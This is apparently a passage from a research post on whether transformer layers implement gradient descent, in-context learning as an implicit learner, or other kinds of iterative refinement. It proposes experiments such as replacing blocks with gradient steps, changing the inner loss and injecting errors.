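The derivative with respect to $\zeta$ at $\zeta = 0$ is exactly the output of attention. If two tokens match the query equally well and have the values 2 and 4, the derivative is 3, their average. But the layer never changes $\zeta$, so it does not perform gradient descent on $F$. The formula also holds for random keys and values. Of these answers, only the kernel gradient descent of Dragutinović and colleagues uses a function that measures error on the examples in a prompt.

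Another question in the post was whether single-layer transformers still look like gradient updates when they aren't trained specifically on regression. The 2023 study by von Oswald and colleagues suggests that some do. They trained transformers to predict the next observation of simulated systems, such as one in which each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state. One layer of linear attention learned to take a single gradient step almost exactly, provided each token already contained two consecutive observations. Deeper softmax transformers learned to join consecutive observations themselves.

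After this training, a seven-layer model could also do linear regression from examples in a prompt. Its error rose briefly before it fell because the model joined every consecutive pair of tokens, treating each label as if it predicted the next, unrelated input.

Predicting a linear system is still close to regression, because the best prediction comes from a least-squares fit to the past. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that one layer of linear attention learns gradient descent on such sequences under a certain condition. When the condition doesn't hold, the layer generally learns something other than plain gradient descent.

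A network may also not need to learn from its context. Yijia Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences from a single hidden Markov model with fixed probabilities. During training, the transformer memorised a linear formula to apply to the last few observations, so it did not have to infer one from each sequence. Its output weights nearly matched the best such formula for a window of eight observations.

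The post's last question was whether any matrices in GPT satisfy the constraints of the regression construction. Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA and GPT-J have too few near-zero weights to match the construction as published. The question is still open because the same computation could exist in other coordinates.

### Passing an error forward

In the comments, a reader compared the hypothesis to predictive coding, and a reply sketched how a GPT model might work this way. The first layer guesses each next token from the current one. Every later layer compares the guesses with the tokens that actually followed, then changes all the guesses in a way that would have reduced the errors. The guess at the last position, where the next token is unknown, improves along with the others, as the prediction for the query does in the regression construction.

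The sketch must change for GPT-style models, in which a position cannot use information from later tokens. The position that guesses the next token therefore cannot compute the error in its guess. The next position has to retrieve the guess, compare it with its own token and pass the error on, so the correction can reach only the next position and those after it.

One could look for this mechanism by using a lens to read the provisional guesses at every position, then searching for attention heads that attend to the previous token and write the difference between the guess and the actual token. Finding a head that attends to the previous token would not be enough, because induction heads, which copy earlier patterns, also depend on such heads.

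A more specific test would change the model's guess without changing the text. Suppose a prompt contains the capital of France as an example, and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2 before reading it, so the error on that token is 0.8. If researchers edit the hidden state to raise the probability to 0.9, the error falls to 0.1. In a model that learns from its errors, the example should then affect later predictions about one-eighth as much. A model that only copies patterns should respond equally in both cases. The writer of the reply had not checked whether GPT contains a circuit that learns from errors in this way. The inverse frequency effect in structural priming is compatible with such a circuit but does not show where it is.

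### What each account predicts

The table compares the main kinds of test. Liu and colleagues worked out how neighbouring updates should behave under averaging and on a smooth path. Most of the other entries follow from the accounts' definitions, not from a published comparison. The last column marks the accounts that a test cannot separate because they predict the same result.

| Test | Loss descent | Implicit learner | Other refinement | Composition | Averaging | Cannot separate |
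|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | Negative; strongly so if each block takes a gradient step | Negative where fitting helps | Negative | Negative where new features help the classifier | Negative | All five, by sign alone |
| One lens for all layers | Works | Works once fitting begins | Works | Fails in early layers | Works | All except composition |
| Repeating a layer | Loss falls, then levels off | Helps only if the prompt has examples | Helps until the estimate settles | Does harm | No gain | Loss descent and other refinement |
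| Correlation of neighbouring updates | High for small steps, low for large ones | High for small steps, low for large ones | Depends on the method | Low | Low | All five, if the correlation is low |
| Sensitivity to the order of examples | No prediction | Some in GPT-style models | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | All five |
| Convergence rate | Depends on the step rule | Depends on the step rule | Any rate | Sudden drops as stages finish | Squared error falls as one over the number of layers | Loss descent and implicit learner |
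| Weight inspection | Symmetric derivatives, if steps are exact | Value matrices that compute errors | Layers read the running estimate | Layers read earlier layers' results | Layers ignore one another's results | Other refinement and composition |

Some tests are better at distinguishing versions of one account than at distinguishing between accounts. For example, Fu and colleagues used the convergence rate to reject plain gradient descent in favour of a second-order method, but an implicit learner could use either method. Measuring order sensitivity mainly tests whether prompting resembles fine-tuning on all the examples at once.

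More than one account may be true of the same network. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, treats specialised circuits and iterative inference as compatible explanations. Experiments should therefore report results for each layer, not just an average.

### Replacing a block with a gradient step

The designs from here on are new, except where a paper is named. The most direct test of loss descent would replace a trained block with an explicit gradient step and run the remaining blocks as usual.

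The replacement must not see the next token, since even a crude step toward the right answer would lower the loss. It also can't use the early-exit prediction $p$ as its own target, because the gradient on the logits would be $p - p = 0$. It needs a separate estimate $\hat q$ of the next token's probabilities, which a tuned lens can compute from the same hidden state. The replacement then makes the update

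$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,J^\top(p-\hat q)$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the final classifier's logits with respect to $h$, and $\eta$ is a step size chosen on separate text. Attention also brings in information from other tokens, which this formula cannot supply. A fair first target is therefore the block's feedforward network, which works on one token at a time.

The result could be expressed as the share of the damage that the replacement repairs:

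$$R = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the loss is 3.00 in the intact network, 3.10 with the block deleted and 3.02 with the gradient step in its place, $R$ is 0.8. The comparison needs at least three controls: the block's average update, a random vector of the same length as the gradient step, and a trained affine map that doesn't use the gradient. The average update is needed because activation gradients share a direction, so a constant vector can lower the loss without any information about the text.

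Deleting one layer often does little damage, which would make $R$ unreliable, so it is better to replace several neighbouring layers. Zhong and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B on ten mathematics problems. The intact model's accuracy was 70%, and average accuracy fell to 60.9% after they removed one block, 48.8% after two consecutive blocks and 28.8% after four. Performance collapsed when they removed eight. Ten problems are few, but the trend suggests that replacing two to four consecutive blocks would leave enough damage to repair.

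The loss descent account would fail this test if the gradient step repaired no more of the damage than the average update did, while the affine map repaired most of it. If gradient steps repaired nearly all the damage over a run of layers, the composition account would be unlikely to hold for those layers.

The closest known experiments used other replacements. In the 2023 study, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers to imitate the softmax layers of a trained transformer, then swapped them in one at a time. From the second layer onward, the loss barely changed when the observations had enough dimensions. The first layer was harder to replace, apparently because it copies tokens, which requires softmax. Because linear attention can perform many operations besides a gradient step, these results don't establish that the original layers performed gradient steps.

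Their result for simpler networks is stronger. In a one-layer linear model, they could mix the trained weights with those of an explicit gradient step with almost no loss in performance. In deep linear models, they could also mix the trained weights with those given by a formula that has 16 parameters per head instead of 3,200. But they found this formula hard to interpret as the algorithm in their theory, so the result for deep models shows that the network is simple, but not that it performs gradient descent.

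Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested whether vision transformers reuse the same operation across layers. They divided a network's layers into phases with similar hidden states and trained one shared block per phase to reproduce the hidden state after every layer. A copy of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, built from two such blocks kept 96% of the original's accuracy when a linear classifier read its output, and a copy with three blocks kept 98%. In the original model, replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, but replacing it with one from a different phase made accuracy collapse.

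This pattern fits neither strict composition, in which every layer has its own job, nor one operation repeated from start to finish. But a shared block need not take gradient steps. An experiment could restrict the block to gradient steps on a learned energy and compare its accuracy with that of an unrestricted block of the same size. A large loss of accuracy would be evidence against descent on a fixed energy within that phase, while a small loss would show only that gradient steps can imitate the phase.

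### Changing the inner loss

Researchers could test the implicit-learner account by changing the loss that the small model should minimise. Squared error is the natural loss for Gaussian noise, and absolute error is the natural loss for Laplace noise, which produces more extreme outliers. They could train two otherwise identical transformers, one on each kind of noise, and then change the value of a single label in a prompt.

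Suppose the small model $y = wx$ has $w = 1$ and the prompt contains the pair (2, 4), so the error is 2. With squared error, the pair's pull on $w$ is the error times the input, which is 4. With absolute error, only the sign of the error counts, so the pull is 2. If the label changes from 4 to 8, the pull rises to 12 with squared error but stays at 2 with absolute error.

This test has to follow the updates from layer to layer, because a direct solution or a Bayesian predictor could also adapt its final prediction to the noise. After its first step, a gradient-based learner responds to the error that remains. Researchers would look for the activation that holds this error for one example and overwrite it, leaving the text unchanged. If the network learns this way, later layers should respond to the new error by the same rule as before.

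If the two transformers kept responding to the original label, or responded to errors in the same way, they would not be descending the supposed inner loss. As a control, researchers would make an equally large change to an unrelated activation. A probe alone would not be enough, because Yijia Dai and colleagues found information about candidate algorithms in early layers that the model's later computation bypassed.

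An experiment by von Oswald and colleagues already tests part of this prediction. They hid part of the simulated system's state, so their theory implied that the small model should use more past observations. The first layer of the trained transformers did carry older observations forward. This changed the inputs to the inner loss but not its shape.

They also proposed increasing the number of dimensions in the observations to test whether a transformer fits a model to its examples or takes a vote among them, weighted by similarity. With more dimensions, the vote becomes less accurate even if the number of observations per dimension stays the same, while the error of a well-tuned least-squares fit hardly changes. A transformer whose error stays low in many dimensions is therefore unlikely to be copying from its nearest examples.

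Changing the output loss at inference would not test loss descent in the same way. The blocks of a trained network take no input from the final classifier, so replacing it changes the gradient but not the blocks' updates. Retraining the blocks for a new output loss would change their updates, but this would also happen in a network that composes features or averages votes, so the change would not tell the accounts apart.

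### Injecting an error

To separate refinement from averaging, one could add a small vector halfway through the network that shifts the early-exit prediction toward a wrong token, then see whether later layers correct this error. Under refinement, if each later layer removes 5% of the error it receives, about 60% remains after ten layers. Under averaging, the layers contribute independently, so their updates do not change and the full error remains. Under composition, later layers may build on the error and enlarge it.

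The hidden state often grows with depth, and normalization then reduces the influence of any vector added earlier. The experiment should therefore measure changes in the later updates as well as the final prediction. It also needs a control vector of the same length that barely affects the early-exit prediction. If the later updates specifically corrected the prediction error, that would rule out pure averaging. No correction would count against refinement, unless the steps were too small to detect.

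*Is One Layer Enough?* reports that earlier studies found self-repair in transformers, meaning that later layers correct or mitigate the errors of earlier ones. Jacobs and colleagues found that the hidden states of vision transformers also tended to correct themselves after small disturbances. But self-repair does not have to come from layers repeating one method. It can also arise because several layers perform overlapping computations, so that one takes over when another fails.

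### Alignment against baselines during training

Repeating the alignment measurement at many points in training would show whether the network learns alignment. The Pythia models are suitable because their developers released copies saved throughout training. The untrained copy and pairs shuffled between passages would serve as the two controls that Belrose and colleagues' experiment lacked.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tracked alignment in their image classifiers during training. The alignment stayed negative in the last group of blocks. The updates tended to grow relative to the hidden state, which weakens the Taylor argument. They report neither control.

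A better experiment would also measure the gradient of the final loss just before and just after each block. Because training tends to remove the average alignment after a block, the strict form of loss descent predicts strong alignment before the block and almost none after it. The other accounts are consistent with the weak alignment after the block but do not predict strong alignment before it. Researchers could reduce label noise by replacing the single correct token with a larger model's probabilities for all tokens.

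If real pairs were no more aligned than shuffled ones at any stage of training, that would be strong evidence against the loss-descent account. If they were more aligned but still far from the limit set by label noise, the result would support only the weaker claim that updates point partly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the difference appeared only in late layers, the account would apply only to those layers.

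*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* tracked another kind of alignment through training, between the implicit weight updates that the context produces in different blocks. For the last token, these updates had no particular structure across blocks at any point in training. This is evidence against small steps in a shared direction, but not against larger or preconditioned steps.

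### The models tested so far

The main measurements of gradient alignment come from old and fairly small models, ResNet-110 (1.7 million weights) in 2017 and Pythia 6.9B in 2023. The clearest evidence for an implicit learner comes from small transformers trained on synthetic data.

Newer studies have not filled this gap. The 2026 studies by Yijia Dai and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters. Researchers have used lenses and layer deletion on models with 70 billion parameters, but neither method can distinguish loss descent from other kinds of refinement. The replacement and error-injection tests require no new training of the main model, so they would be practical first experiments on larger models with public weights.
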